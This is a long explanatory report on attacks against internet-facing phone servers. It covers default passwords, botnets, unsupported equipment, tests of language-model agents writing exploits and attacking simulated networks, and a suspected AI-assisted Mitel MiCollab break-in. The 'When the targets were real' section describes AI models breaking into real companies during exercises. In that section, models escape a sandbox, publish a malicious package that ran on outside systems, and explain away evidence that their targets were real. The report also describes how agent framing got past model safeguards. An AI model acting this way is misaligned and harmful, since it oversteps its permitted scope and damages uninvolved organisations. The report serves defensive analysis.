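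Default passwords still give attackers access to new equipment. A botnet called Dysphoria, which appeared in 2026, spreads through default and weak passwords as well as known flaws, according to the government notice *Large-scale activity of “Dysphoria” botnet targeting IoT devices detected*. XLab's *Botnet Rising Star*, written with China's national incident-response centre, reports over 200,000 devices in the botnet. Shadowserver's *CRITICAL* (2026) reports about 296,000 in August. The botnet may have grown between the two counts, or the two groups may have measured it differently.

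In a much smaller case in July 2025, GreyNoise noticed about 90 addresses attacking other machines from a rural part of New Mexico with just over 3,000 inhabitants. All belonged to the equipment or customers of one small utility that provides internet access. The traffic was all Telnet, an old, unencrypted way to log in to a device remotely, and included attempts to use default passwords. GreyNoise concluded that many of the devices could carry voice calls, and it found about 500 addresses worldwide that behaved similarly.

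GreyNoise linked only some of the 500 addresses to voice equipment and didn't identify exact models for every system, so news reports of a botnet of more than 500 voice-enabled routers go further than the evidence. GreyNoise saw these devices trying default passwords on others, which suggests but doesn't prove that they still had their own factory passwords.

FreePBX's maker published an advisory about a ready-made login on 15 May 2026, according to CraftedSignal's *FreePBX Security-Reporting userman Unauthenticated Hard-Coded Credentials Vulnerability* (2026). The login comes with a template for setting up the User Control Panel, the web page where staff manage their own phone settings. If an administrator switched the template on and didn't change the login straight away, a stranger might be able to use it.

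The advisory calls these credentials hard-coded, but the administrator can change them, so in practice they are easily overlooked default credentials. The UAE Cyber Security Council gives the flaw a score of 9.1. MITRE's *CVE-2026-46376* (2026), the official record, includes an assessment from 29 May that found no exploitation. That record lists 16.0.45 and 17.0.7 as the repaired versions, but CraftedSignal lists the same two as affected, so an owner running either should also check the login. The number of servers with the template switched on and its login unchanged is unknown, and a scan that stops at the login page can't measure it.

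### Old equipment and old flaws

Most figures on unsupported equipment count flaws rather than machines. VulnCheck's *Exploring the Network Edge* (2026) examined 181 flaws in routers, firewalls and other edge devices that the company added to its list of exploited flaws in 2025. Of these, 42.5% affected products that were at the end of their life or probably so. That figure is partly an estimate, because VulnCheck counted a product as "likely" end-of-life if it had received no updates for two years. Phone servers weren't among the report's categories.

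Botnets were known to use 35 of the 181 flaws. VulnCheck says 65% of these were in unsupported or probably unsupported products, but its own breakdown gives 21 of 35, or 60%. Both figures are higher than the share for edge-device flaws in general. The seven flaws linked to ransomware were all in equipment made for businesses.

Only 43 of the 181 flaws appear in CISA's KEV catalogue. VulnCheck says one likely reason is that CISA normally requires a fix to exist before it lists a flaw, and abandoned products often never get one. An owner who checks old equipment only against the KEV catalogue could therefore find no listed flaws and wrongly conclude that it is safe.

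Attackers also keep trying flaws much older than the equipment's last update. Nearly 40% of the 100 flaws that attackers targeted most in 2025 affected end-of-life devices, according to Cisco. Cisco Talos, the company's threat-research group, ranked a flaw that had been public for three weeks first on its list for the year and one disclosed 12 years earlier seventh.

Frequent attempts to exploit an old flaw are weak evidence that it still often works, because attackers can leave an exploit in a script with almost no effort. GreyNoise's *2026 State of the Edge Report* (2026) counted 7.3 million sessions aimed at flaws from before 2015, four times as many as were aimed at flaws from 2023 and 2024. Most targeted a single 26-year-old flaw. The 7.3 million sessions made up about 0.25% of the hostile sessions GreyNoise recorded in the second half of 2025.

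### Opportunity without AI

Even a low success rate makes this many systems attractive to criminals. If one in twenty of the 4,000 Switchvox systems was real and still vulnerable, an attacker who tried them all would get into 200. A script making one attempt per second, slower than the password guessing that CloudSEK recorded on its decoy phone server, would finish the list in 67 minutes. CISA rated the Switchvox flaw as automatable in an assessment reproduced by GCVE (2026), so the attacker would not need a language model.

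CISA rated the flaw behind the 900 compromised FreePBX servers as not automatable, according to GCVE (2025), presumably because it requires a login. That rating doesn't show that the attackers used AI, because there are other ways to get a login, and Fortinet attributed the campaign to a group that has also exploited a FreePBX flaw from 2019. The web shells on these servers would also look the same from outside whether a person, a script or an AI agent installed them.

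The number of reachable machines doesn't depend on how attackers find them either. Shodan would have shown the same 4,000 systems even if no criminal had access to a language model, and Mirai's operators built their botnet years before such models were useful to them. AI comes up in two of these investigations, both times on the defenders' side. GreyNoise's staff used Anthropic's Claude to explore their data on the New Mexico devices. After two companies found the same Switchvox flaw, Hanley expected language models to make such duplicate discoveries normal, which would give attackers a better chance of finding a flaw before its maker fixes it.

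## What tests of language-model agents show

Language-model agents can now complete a long exploit chain through a simulated company network without human help. Much of the evidence comes from controlled tests, in which researchers choose the targets and count the successes. The rest comes from a few accidents in 2026, when models under test broke into real organisations. Researchers have not reported an attack on a phone server in any of the controlled tests, and nearly all the tests used modern software, so they are better evidence about agents than about old equipment.

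### Turning a published flaw into an attack

Many attacks begin with a publicly known flaw. Its CVE entry describes the problem in a sentence or two, and someone then has to write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) gave this job to a team of agents called CVE-Genie. Some agents collect the security advisory, the fix and the source code, and install the vulnerable version of the software. Others write the exploit and a separate check that it works. At most stages, another agent reviews the work and sends it back if it finds mistakes.

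CVE-Genie reproduced 428 (51%) of 841 flaws in 440 open-source projects, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. All the flaws were published after the models' training data ended. Each attempt was limited to $5 and 45 minutes, and CVE-Genie got up to two more tries at any flaw it failed to reproduce. In an earlier trial, successful attempts cost about $2 and failed ones up to $4, so the $2.77 average probably includes both. That would put the cost of each working exploit at about $5.40.

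The agents had a lot of help, always including the source code and often the fix, which shows where the mistake was. About half of the advisories also included a demonstration of the attack. Among flaws of the 25 most common kinds, CVE-Genie reproduced 56% of those with a demonstration and 43% of those without. Of 15 flaws it could reliably reproduce with full information, it reproduced nine when given only the source code and the short CVE description. A single agent working alone reproduced none of the 15.

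CVE-Genie's results for the kinds of flaw in the FreePBX chain were close to its average. It succeeded on 11 of 21 database injections and 8 of 15 faulty login checks. It did much worse on desktop programs, succeeding on 6 of 34, partly because it can type commands but can't click on things.

The 51% is the share of flaws for which the agents produced an exploit, not the chance that an attack on a particular server will work. Once an exploit exists, a script can reuse it. The agents attacked a copy of the software on their own computer, with nobody watching for intruders, which made the job easier than a real attack. But they had to install that copy first, and many attempts failed at this step. In one trial they installed only 32 of 60 projects. An attacker whose target is already running on the internet can skip the installation, though most would prefer a copy to practise on.

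Many appliances run closed software, so it matters whether agents can build exploits without source code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this by giving Claude Mythos Preview 21 patches for flaws in the core of Windows. The model built eight complete exploit chains that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. It also built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent patches for the Firefox browser. Anthropic notes that an attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But a patch gives attackers something to work from, and owners who install it late face most of the risk.

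### Simulated networks

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested the later stages of a break-in, when the intruder moves between machines. They built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines each. One was based on the 2017 break-in at the credit-reporting company Equifax, where attackers exploited a known flaw on two web servers, found readable passwords there and used them to take data from 48 databases. They counted an attack as successful if it captured at least one important machine or set of data.

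The Incalmo system succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks. The best earlier tool, running the same model, succeeded in three. Successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

The improvement came from the help built into Incalmo. With the earlier tool, the models had to write every command themselves, and they completed between 1% and 30% of the necessary tasks, depending on the model. In Incalmo, the model only decides what to do next, such as scanning a network or infecting a machine, and specialised software carries it out. With that help, even small, cheap models succeeded in most of the networks. The models' main weakness was carrying out the steps, and a skilled programmer can fix that once for everyone who uses the tool.

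All the networks contained known flaws, and Singer and colleagues designed both the networks and Incalmo. Incalmo did far worse when another team tried it on a network that neither group had built.

### Agents and professionals on a university network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared AI agents with human testers in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They hired ten professionals, at $2,000 each, to look for flaws in a large research university's computer-science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. They gave the same task to several agent systems, including their own, ARTEMIS. The professionals had accounts with a student's permissions, and the agents worked from the same kind of computer as the professionals. Nobody had arranged a route through the network in advance.

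ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of the 11 flaws it reported were real. The scoring formula gave extra credit for technical difficulty and severity, and ARTEMIS would have come third by a simple count of real flaws.

The version of ARTEMIS that came second combined models from several companies and cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 the study's abstract gives for a professional. The abstract's figure of $18 an hour is for a version that used only GPT-5. That version came seventh, ahead of half the professionals, and only six of its 11 reports were correct. As of late 2025, the study had not found an agent that was both as good as a strong professional and much cheaper.

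The other agent systems did poorly. Incalmo got stuck while surveying the network and found nothing, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its rigid task plan. Two others refused the task because of their models' safeguards. ARTEMIS used the same models and was never refused, so whether the safeguards took effect depended heavily on how the surrounding software presented the request.

Six of the ten professionals found a flaw in a controller that staff use to manage a server remotely. None found the same flaw in an older controller, because its encryption was so outdated that their browsers would not open the page, and they gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS, which worked from a command line, connected to the older controller and broke in. The same could happen with an old phone server whose login page no longer opens in a modern browser. Its owner may think nobody can reach it, but an agent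 could do so easily. This result comes from a single machine, and any of the professionals could have connected with ordinary tools if they had thought to try.

Working from a command line handicapped ARTEMIS in other cases. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a graphical remote-control page, which ARTEMIS missed. ARTEMIS also reported that default credentials had worked on a system when the server had only sent it back to the login page. That kind of mistake would be a problem for anyone using an agent to check thousands of machines for factory passwords, whether to secure the machines or break into them.

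Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. It had apparently been able to exploit the flaws but hadn't recognised where to look. Newer models might well improve on this, since recognising a promising clue depends more on judgement than on tools.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The study therefore measured how well people and agents found flaws, but not whether they could do so unnoticed. It involved only ten professionals and one university, so a second trial could easily produce a different ranking.

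### Newer models, harder networks

The models in these academic studies date mostly from 2025, and later ones are considerably better. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before and after release, has the best record of this improvement. Its tests use "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which the model must complete a long attack by itself.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two of these ranges, a 32-step attack on a company and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The models got further when given more computing power per attempt. Each doubling added about the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker can therefore improve the chance of success by letting the agent work for longer, although each further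 gain takes twice as much additional computing power as the one before.

The company range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. NIST, the US standards agency, estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, in April 2026. AISI reports that a newer version of the model then completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

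These results are limited because The Last Ones was a weakly defended network and its designers had planted a route through it, so a model that kept looking was bound to have something to find. AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, largely avoids these problems because it has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved the range in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

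"Every completed run" leaves out any runs that stopped early, so it isn't quite a success rate for all attempts. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which a criminal using the public versions would have to get around. But the models found ways through the network that its designers hadn't intended, which is much closer to what an attacker does. The result also leaves AISI without a measure of how much further these models could go, as the headline *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) suggests.

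In another test, AISI had several models look for weaknesses in its own computer systems. One of them found a chain of five steps that would have let an ordinary user access other people's work and data. Finding it cost less than £150 in model fees, and the whole project less than £1,000. AISI's engineers could follow the chain once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Here too, nobody had planted the flaw.

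A criminal who wants to avoid safeguards can use an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. In 2025 these models were six to ten months behind the best models on AISI's internal cyber tests. A later comparison found a smaller gap, but AISI cautioned that it didn't cover the more recent gains by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. NIST found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did significantly worse than the leading models on The Last Ones. In a separate test of exploit writing, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target in 41 attempts, while the strongest models did so in 20 of 41 on average.

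### Anthropic's five chains

The most technically difficult results come from Anthropic. In October 2026 the company announced that an unreleased research model had built five working exploit chains (The Hacker News, *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws*, 2026). All the targets were modern software rather than old appliances.

| Target | What the exploit achieved | What an attacker would need | Fixed in 2026 |
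|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Running code on the computer, outside the browser's protections | The user to visit a page | 20 October |
| Safari | Reading data from other websites where the user is logged in | The user to visit a page | 29 June |
| Android | Copying photos and other data from a locked phone | The phone itself | Yes, according to Anthropic; no date given |
| Windows | Crashing a server and keeping it down | A server that accepts a newer web protocol | April |
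| Linux | Full control of a server, without a login | A server using a particular network feature | 15 October |

The Chrome chain used four separate flaws in turn. Chrome has several layers of protection around web pages, and an attacker has to defeat each one, so only a few specialist teams used to combine flaws this way. Anthropic says the model needed "initial prompting" and "little human involvement" but doesn't break down what people did at each step. Apple and Google credit Anthropic and Claude with finding specific flaws, which confirms that the flaws were real but doesn't show how much of each chain the model built alone.

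Of the five, the Linux result is the most relevant to internet-facing equipment, because the attack works over the network and requires no login or user mistake. Many phone servers run Linux, but the network feature involved is a fairly recent addition, so a server not updated for ten years probably doesn't have it. An exploit for current software may not work on old equipment, though such equipment has plenty of other flaws.

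### What is missing: phone systems

Ullah and colleagues sorted CVE-Genie's targets into 11 categories, from web applications to blockchain software, but none was for telephony. The closest category was embedded and networking software, where the agents reproduced 11 of 27 flaws. Singer and colleagues' networks and AISI's ranges imitate office networks or industrial plants. The university network in the ARTEMIS study may have included some phones, but Lin and colleagues don't mention any in the findings they describe.

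An old phone server should be easier to break into than Chrome, because it may be protected only by a login page and lack fixes for recent flaws. Someone committing toll fraud can also skip the stages that agents struggled with most in the tests, such as moving between machines.

But agents may have some difficulty with old phone servers. A model has probably seen much less about a discontinued Canadian phone server than about Linux or Chrome, and it may not be able to get a copy to practise on. CVE-Genie often exhausted its budget on web applications with poor documentation, which is also common among old appliances. Some of these appliances have settings pages that depend on graphical features that gave ARTEMIS trouble. On balance, the agents that solved Zero Energy could probably break into many neglected phone servers, but this is an inference from other kinds of target.

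### When the targets were real

Several models attacked real organisations in 2026 without their testers intending it. Most of these attacks happened during capture-the-flag exercises, where the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during a security test run by the company Irregular. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Irregular had invented a company for the test, but its name overlapped with a real internet domain. Some of the test machines were also connected to the internet by mistake. In one run, which Sinkewicz's *Google Gemini accessed protected systems of 3 real companies* (2026) also describes, Gemini kept trying passwords until it got in. In two other runs, it found login details openly available online and used them to enter other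 companies' systems.

Google said that Gemini stopped once it determined that the companies were real, and that the companies suffered no damage. Google didn't regard the behaviour as misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini took no information from the systems it entered.

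Anthropic found its own cases by searching old records. On 21 July OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test through a zero-day and gone on to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three break-ins:

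- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target. In four separate runs it obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
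- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's internet-facing application, using exposed credentials and a database injection. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other cases as serious. As with Gemini, Claude's prompts didn't specify which systems were off limits, and a configuration mistake had left the internet connection open. Irregular built all of these exercises.

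In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude's prompts described everything as simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, for example, correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the target was real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

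AISI also had an accident. According to its *Incident Report*, on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems and traced them to agents that had been acting against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the internet connection was deliberate in this case. AISI paused its riskiest tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that most of its testing resumed around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also mentions a press report that a model from Meta had hacked another company during a test.

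### Weak logins on real systems

For the owner of a phone server, how easily the models got in matters more than why they did it, since a criminal would order such an attack deliberately. Anthropic describes the methods in its first three incidents as basic, such as exploiting weak passwords and functions that required no login. Gemini needed only passwords. Although these models can build exploit chains against modern browsers, they got into real companies with methods an amateur could have used twenty years ago.

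Ordinary precautions, such as limiting failed logins and requiring two-factor authentication, would probably have stopped much of this. The login details that Gemini found online also needed to be cancelled and replaced.

The accidents can't show how common weak logins are, because the models entered perhaps a dozen organisations in all and the accounts omit companies that kept them out. The research model that scanned 9,000 targets broke into one, but that isn't a success rate of one in 9,000, because scanning a target isn't trying to break into it. The cases also aren't fully independent. Irregular built the exercises for both Google and Anthropic, and both sets of cases involve an invented company that shares its name with a real one, so the same company could appear in both.

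Opus 4.7 chose its target because of a name clash, not because a scan had marked it as vulnerable, and it got in on four separate runs. This is a fairly arbitrary way to pick a company, and it would be unlikely to turn up a weak system if such systems were very rare. The evidence is modest, because Anthropic would have had no break-in to report if the company had been secure.

AISI acknowledges that its earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, a common criticism of controlled tests. This makes them easier than a well-defended network, which should notice an agent making thousands of noisy attempts. But of the three organisations affected by the accidents in Anthropic's July account, Anthropic reached two, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A range without defenders may therefore resemble the networks of many small organisations, including those that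 leave a phone server unattended for years.

Two organisations are far too few to estimate how often intrusions go unnoticed, and the sample is again biased, because a company that spotted the attack early might have shut the model out. PyPI, the public software library where Mythos 5 had placed its malicious package, did much better. Its automated systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 machines had already installed it.

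The attackers' own records are a better source than the exercises or the accidents for estimating how often criminals succeed with agents.

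## The November 2026 break-in through a Mitel phone server

On Sunday 15 November 2026, attackers broke into a company through its MiCollab server, a Mitel product that combines phone calls, chat and video meetings. APEX Labs, a security research team at the consulting company Accenture, investigated the break-in and published its findings ten days later as *When patch day comes too late*. The team suspects that AI ran parts of the attack. The case is valuable evidence, even though AI's part in it is uncertain, because none of the controlled tests of language-model agents reported an attack on a phone server.

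### Thirty-two minutes to the directory

The attackers got in through MiCollab's conferencing component. According to KBY Technologies' *Mitel MiCollab CVE-2026-133323 on CISA KEV* (2026), people outside a company use it to join the company's meetings, so it has to accept connections from strangers.

ThreatRoundup's *MiCollab Zero-Days* (2026), a summary of Accenture's findings, gives the order of events. The attackers first checked which version of MiCollab the server was running. A minute later they used an authentication bypass, and then uploaded two files. Twelve minutes after their first request, they ran a command through a web shell. Within 30 minutes they had complete control of the server.

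Like many appliances, MiCollab stores a login for the staff directory. At 32 minutes the attackers used that login to get into a domain controller, the server that holds the directory and checks passwords for a Windows network. They copied directory records and tried to get the passwords of service accounts, which belong to programs rather than people. They also found readable passwords in shared folders.

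About 20 hours after the first request, the attackers were using custom software to copy databases from backup and business servers. They sent the copies out over hundreds of short encrypted connections, which are probably harder to notice than one large transfer.

By then it was probably Monday 16 November, the day Mitel released its patch. Installing the patch that day would not have stopped the theft, because the attackers already had valid logins for other machines. But the company had most of a day between the directory login and the theft to notice the intruders.

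The attackers deleted their requests from the phone server's logs. The company had a reverse proxy, a separate machine that receives visitors' requests and passes them to the server. The proxy didn't stop the attack, but ThreatRoundup advises other owners to check the logs on any such machine, since an intruder who controls only the phone server can't edit them.

*32 минуты до сердца корпоративной сети* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the case, makes clear that all these times are counted from the first request investigators found. The attackers may have examined the server earlier from another address. Their preparation must also have taken far longer than 32 minutes, since they had to find or buy several unreported flaws, learn how to combine them and write software to copy the databases.

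The attackers may already have used the flaws elsewhere. Another organisation's MiCollab server had been in contact with the same attacker-controlled server since 9 November. Accenture couldn't establish how the attackers got into that organisation's server, but it believes they were running a wider campaign to steal data and extort money from the owners. It hasn't linked them to any known group. Nobody has published a count of victims. Scans in 2024 found thousands of MiCollab systems online, so the attackers probably had many other targets.

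### Five flaws and one patch

Mitel published its advisory, MISA-2026-0012, on 16 November and revised it on 24 November. It covers five flaws that attackers can exploit without logging in. *Hackers Seized a Mitel Phone Server in 30 Minutes With Five Zero-Days* (Faisal, 2026) gives the scores below. CISA added all five flaws to its KEV catalogue on 25 November. Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026) and ThreatRoundup report the deadlines for US federal agencies.

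| Flaw | Class | Score | Federal deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-133323 | Command injection | 10.0 | 28 November |
| CVE-2026-133303 | XML injection (commands hidden in structured data) | 9.0 | 28 November |
| CVE-2026-133311 | Unauthorised access to information | 5.9 | 9 December |
| CVE-2026-133275 | Unrestricted file upload | 5.3 | 28 November |
| CVE-2026-133324 | Authentication bypass | 5.3 | 28 November |

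Mitel rated the command injection and the XML injection critical and the other three flaws medium. According to KBY Technologies, Mitel warned that exploiting the flaws together "can significantly amplify their impact". Mitel had used the same wording in April about other MiCollab flaws, so it may be standard, but it was accurate here. After checking the version, the attackers started with a login bypass and two uploads, and the flaws of those types have the lowest scores of the five.

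An organisation that treats only flaws scored above 7 as urgent would have put off fixing both. This would have done little harm if it installed Mitel's patch to fix the critical flaws, because the same patch fixes all five. Ranking by score is more harmful when the organisation looks for signs of a break-in. CISA marked only the two critical flaws as needing a forensic check. Staff who searched their records only for traces of those two could miss the bypass and the uploads, which came first and may be the earliest evidence left.

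CISA gave federal agencies three days to deal with the two flaws that score 5.3 but two weeks for the one that scores 5.9. The deadlines bind only those agencies, but they are a better guide to urgency than the scores because CISA knew that attackers were using the flaws.

No ranking method could have helped the company on 15 November, when the flaws had no published score and no patch.

Owners who acted promptly after that could still have been misled about which versions needed the fix. Mitel listed version 10.3.0.18 and all earlier versions as vulnerable, and its fix is a separate patch installed on top of 10.3.0.18. But CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans Mitel MiCollab* (2026), a French government notice of 17 November, listed only versions before 10.3.0.18, and Faisal reported that 10.3.0.18 contained the fixes. Someone already running that version could have concluded from either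 account that there was nothing to install.

The advice on checking logs was inconsistent too. KBY Technologies told owners to check their logs from 16 November, which would miss the one break-in whose date Accenture has confirmed. ThreatRoundup suggested starting from 6 November, a few days before the other organisation's server was in contact with the attackers.

### A supported product with a long history of flaws

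The flaws were zero-days in a product that Mitel still supported and regularly fixed. A company that had installed every available update by 15 November would have been just as vulnerable, so neglect did not cause this break-in. Faisal writes that the attacks began before Mitel knew the flaws existed. That is unlikely for the attack on 15 November, because Mitel had a patch ready the next day, but either way owners had no patch to install when the attack happened.

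Mitel had already fixed three critical flaws in MiCollab that year, all of which attackers could exploit without logging in. In April, Mitel (2026) announced a database injection flaw in the conferencing component, along with a separate flaw that gave a logged-in attacker more rights. It announced a command injection flaw in a different component in June and another in the conferencing component in July. The conferencing component needed another critical fix in November.

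This doesn't show what happened at the other organisation. If it hadn't installed the July update, for example, the attackers could have used the older flaw. Neglect may have contributed there, although it didn't contribute to the break-in that Accenture reconstructed.

Attackers' interest in MiCollab goes back at least two years. *Mitel Micollab Critical Advisory* (2024), from the Western Australian government's security centre (WA SOC), lists two flaws in MiCollab's voicemail component, each with a score of 9.8. Dark Reading's *Bypass Bug Revives Critical N-Day in Mitel MiCollab* (2024) explains how they were connected. A newly discovered bypass removed the only barrier that had kept attackers from exploiting a critical flaw that was already public.

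Researchers at watchTowr also found a way to read files on the server, which they reported to Mitel in late August 2024. Mitel still had no patch three months later, according to TechRadar's *Mitel collaboration software zero-day strings along a previously patched vulnerability*.

By January 2025 criminals were exploiting two MiCollab flaws, according to *Active exploitation affecting Mitel MiCollab* (2025) from New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC. CVE-2024-41713 was an authentication bypass, and CVE-2024-55550 let someone with an administrator's login read files on the server.

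In June 2025 the agency reported a new flaw that got around the patch for the bypass and again let strangers perform administrator actions (NCSC's *Cyber Security Alert* (2025)). The alert had no CVE number, but it probably concerns CVE-2025-52913, a flaw with much the same effect that Mitel (2025) had described in an advisory earlier that month. Owners who had followed the January warning were exposed until they updated again. In July Mitel announced another database injection flaw, which it rated high severity and which required a login to exploit.

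This record may have encouraged attackers to look for more flaws. It also makes MiCollab an odd example to use in arguing against unsupported equipment, because attackers kept finding ways in despite Mitel's repeated fixes.

### The evidence for AI

Accenture based its suspicion on network traffic, which showed the attackers' server exchanging data with two commercial AI services that Accenture hasn't named. According to Faisal, this traffic resumed after a gap of more than eight hours, in the same second that the attackers sent the request bypassing MiCollab's login. Antipov adds that commands kept running while the observed traffic contained no sign of a human operator.

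News reports describe Accenture's conclusion with different degrees of confidence. According to ThreatRoundup, the researchers assessed that the AI services drove parts of the intrusion. Faisal says they called the link suspected rather than confirmed. Kovacs (2026) uses "suspected" in the headline, *Mitel MiCollab Zero-Days Exploited in Suspected AI-Assisted Attacks*, and "likely" in the summary. The attackers quite likely used AI for something, but the evidence that a model chose the steps of the break-in is weaker.

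The AI traffic resumed in the same second as the bypass, which is the strongest part of the case. If it had resumed at a random moment in the eight hours, the chance of that would have been about 1 in 29,000. But people don't start work at random moments. If one of the attackers started several programs within the same ten minutes that day, the chance was 1 in 600. If investigators would also have been equally struck by a match with any of a dozen requests, it was about 1 in 50.

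That is still low enough to suggest that one program both contacted the AI service and attacked the server. The program could have been an agent, or an ordinary attack script that sent each reply to a model for a summary while a person decided what to do next.

The attackers checked the server's version about a minute before they used the bypass, apparently while there was still no AI traffic. This is harder to explain if an agent ran the whole attack, because an agent would normally have consulted its model before making that first request. A script may have checked the version and then handed over to an agent.

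Investigators may also have missed earlier traffic during the eight hours that seemed silent. They had only sampled data, which record a fraction of what passes through a network and can miss short exchanges. Such data can show that two machines communicated, but connections to AI services are normally encrypted, which hides the questions and answers. Accenture acknowledged that it couldn't determine how the attackers had used the services.

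It did suggest some possibilities, including help with the exploit or the web shell, sorting stolen files and preparing material for extortion. The traffic came at the start of the break-in, when the attackers had taken nothing from this company, but they may already have had files from the other organisation to sort.

An attacker's server might also contact these services to use stolen AI accounts. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) describes criminals who hijack companies' AI resources and leave the companies with the charges. This could account for some of the traffic, though it wouldn't explain the timing.

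The attack's speed is weak evidence of AI. Singer and colleagues' agents completed attacks on simulated networks in under an hour, so an agent could plausibly reach a domain controller in 32 minutes, but so could a skilled person with an exploit prepared in advance. Anyone who had studied MiCollab closely enough to attack it with zero-days probably knew that it stored a directory login, which would explain why the attackers used that login so soon after taking control.

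Eleven minutes passed between the bypass and the first command through the web shell. A working script could have done this in seconds. The delay is consistent with either a person or a model solving a problem along the way.

Commands can run without a visible operator for several ordinary reasons. A script can issue them, and copying a large database can take hours with nobody at the keyboard. The operator may also have connected by a route that investigators weren't observing, or the sampling may have missed the connection.

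The two AI companies could probably settle the question if they still have their records. They could check what the attackers' server sent them at the second of the bypass. Requests containing the phone server's replies, followed by answers containing the attackers' next commands, would be close to proof that a model was directing the attack. Requests to translate a ransom note would point to a much smaller role. The files on the attackers' server could provide similar evidence.

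Complete traffic records for the first 32 minutes would also help distinguish an AI agent from a person who asked an AI for occasional help. An agent consults its model between actions, so its traffic should alternate regularly between the AI service and the victim, while a person's traffic would be less regular. The one match that Faisal reports is not enough to tell which pattern occurred.

Microsoft linked another attack to a specific AI tool, CyberStrikeAI, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). In that attack, on an internet provider, intruders planted web shells on three servers within 13 minutes. Identifying the tool is better evidence of AI assistance than a connection to an AI service, which people use for many purposes.

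### What older phone servers have in common with this one

On 15 November, there was no fix for the flaws, so the company could protect itself only by limiting who could reach the phone server and what the server could reach. Mitel released its patch the next day. Owners of unsupported equipment are in much the same position until they replace it.

The later stages of the attack didn't depend on the server's age either. The attackers found a stored login, used it on a machine that accepted it and deleted the evidence from the local logs. An exchange from 2009 that stores a directory login could give an intruder the same route into the network. One that was never connected to the directory would be less useful for this, but an intruder could still use it for toll fraud.

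Old equipment differs most from maintained equipment in how attackers get in. The attackers needed unreported flaws to enter an up-to-date MiCollab server, and such flaws usually take skill or money to obtain. On a neglected server, an old public flaw or a factory password may be enough. A group that can break into a maintained phone system in half an hour should have little trouble with a neglected one, but the MiCollab case can't show how often criminals attack neglected systems.

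Some owners of old MiCollab systems don't know whether these have the same flaws. KBY Technologies points out that Mitel's advisory covers only supported versions, so owners can't assume that an unsupported version is safe just because it isn't listed. Older releases often share code with newer ones, so it is safer to assume that they are vulnerable.

### Exploited again, with no fix

On 2 December Mitel published another advisory, MISA-2026-0015. Attackers were exploiting further flaws in MiCollab and in MiVoice Business Solution Virtual Instance, a related phone product, and Mitel was still developing security updates. Mitel rated the problem critical but didn't give CVE numbers or say what kind of flaws were involved. As of 6 December it had not named a fixed version, according to KBY Technologies' *Mitel MiCollab and MiVB SVI MISA-2026-0015* (2026).

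A server with the November patch may still be vulnerable. ThreatRoundup's *Mitel MiCollab and MiVB Exploited, and There's No Patch Yet* (2026) notes that such a server can be running a version on the new list, and that Mitel hasn't said whether the two sets of flaws are related. The new flaws could be separate mistakes, or the November patch could be incomplete, as the patch for the 2024 bypass was.

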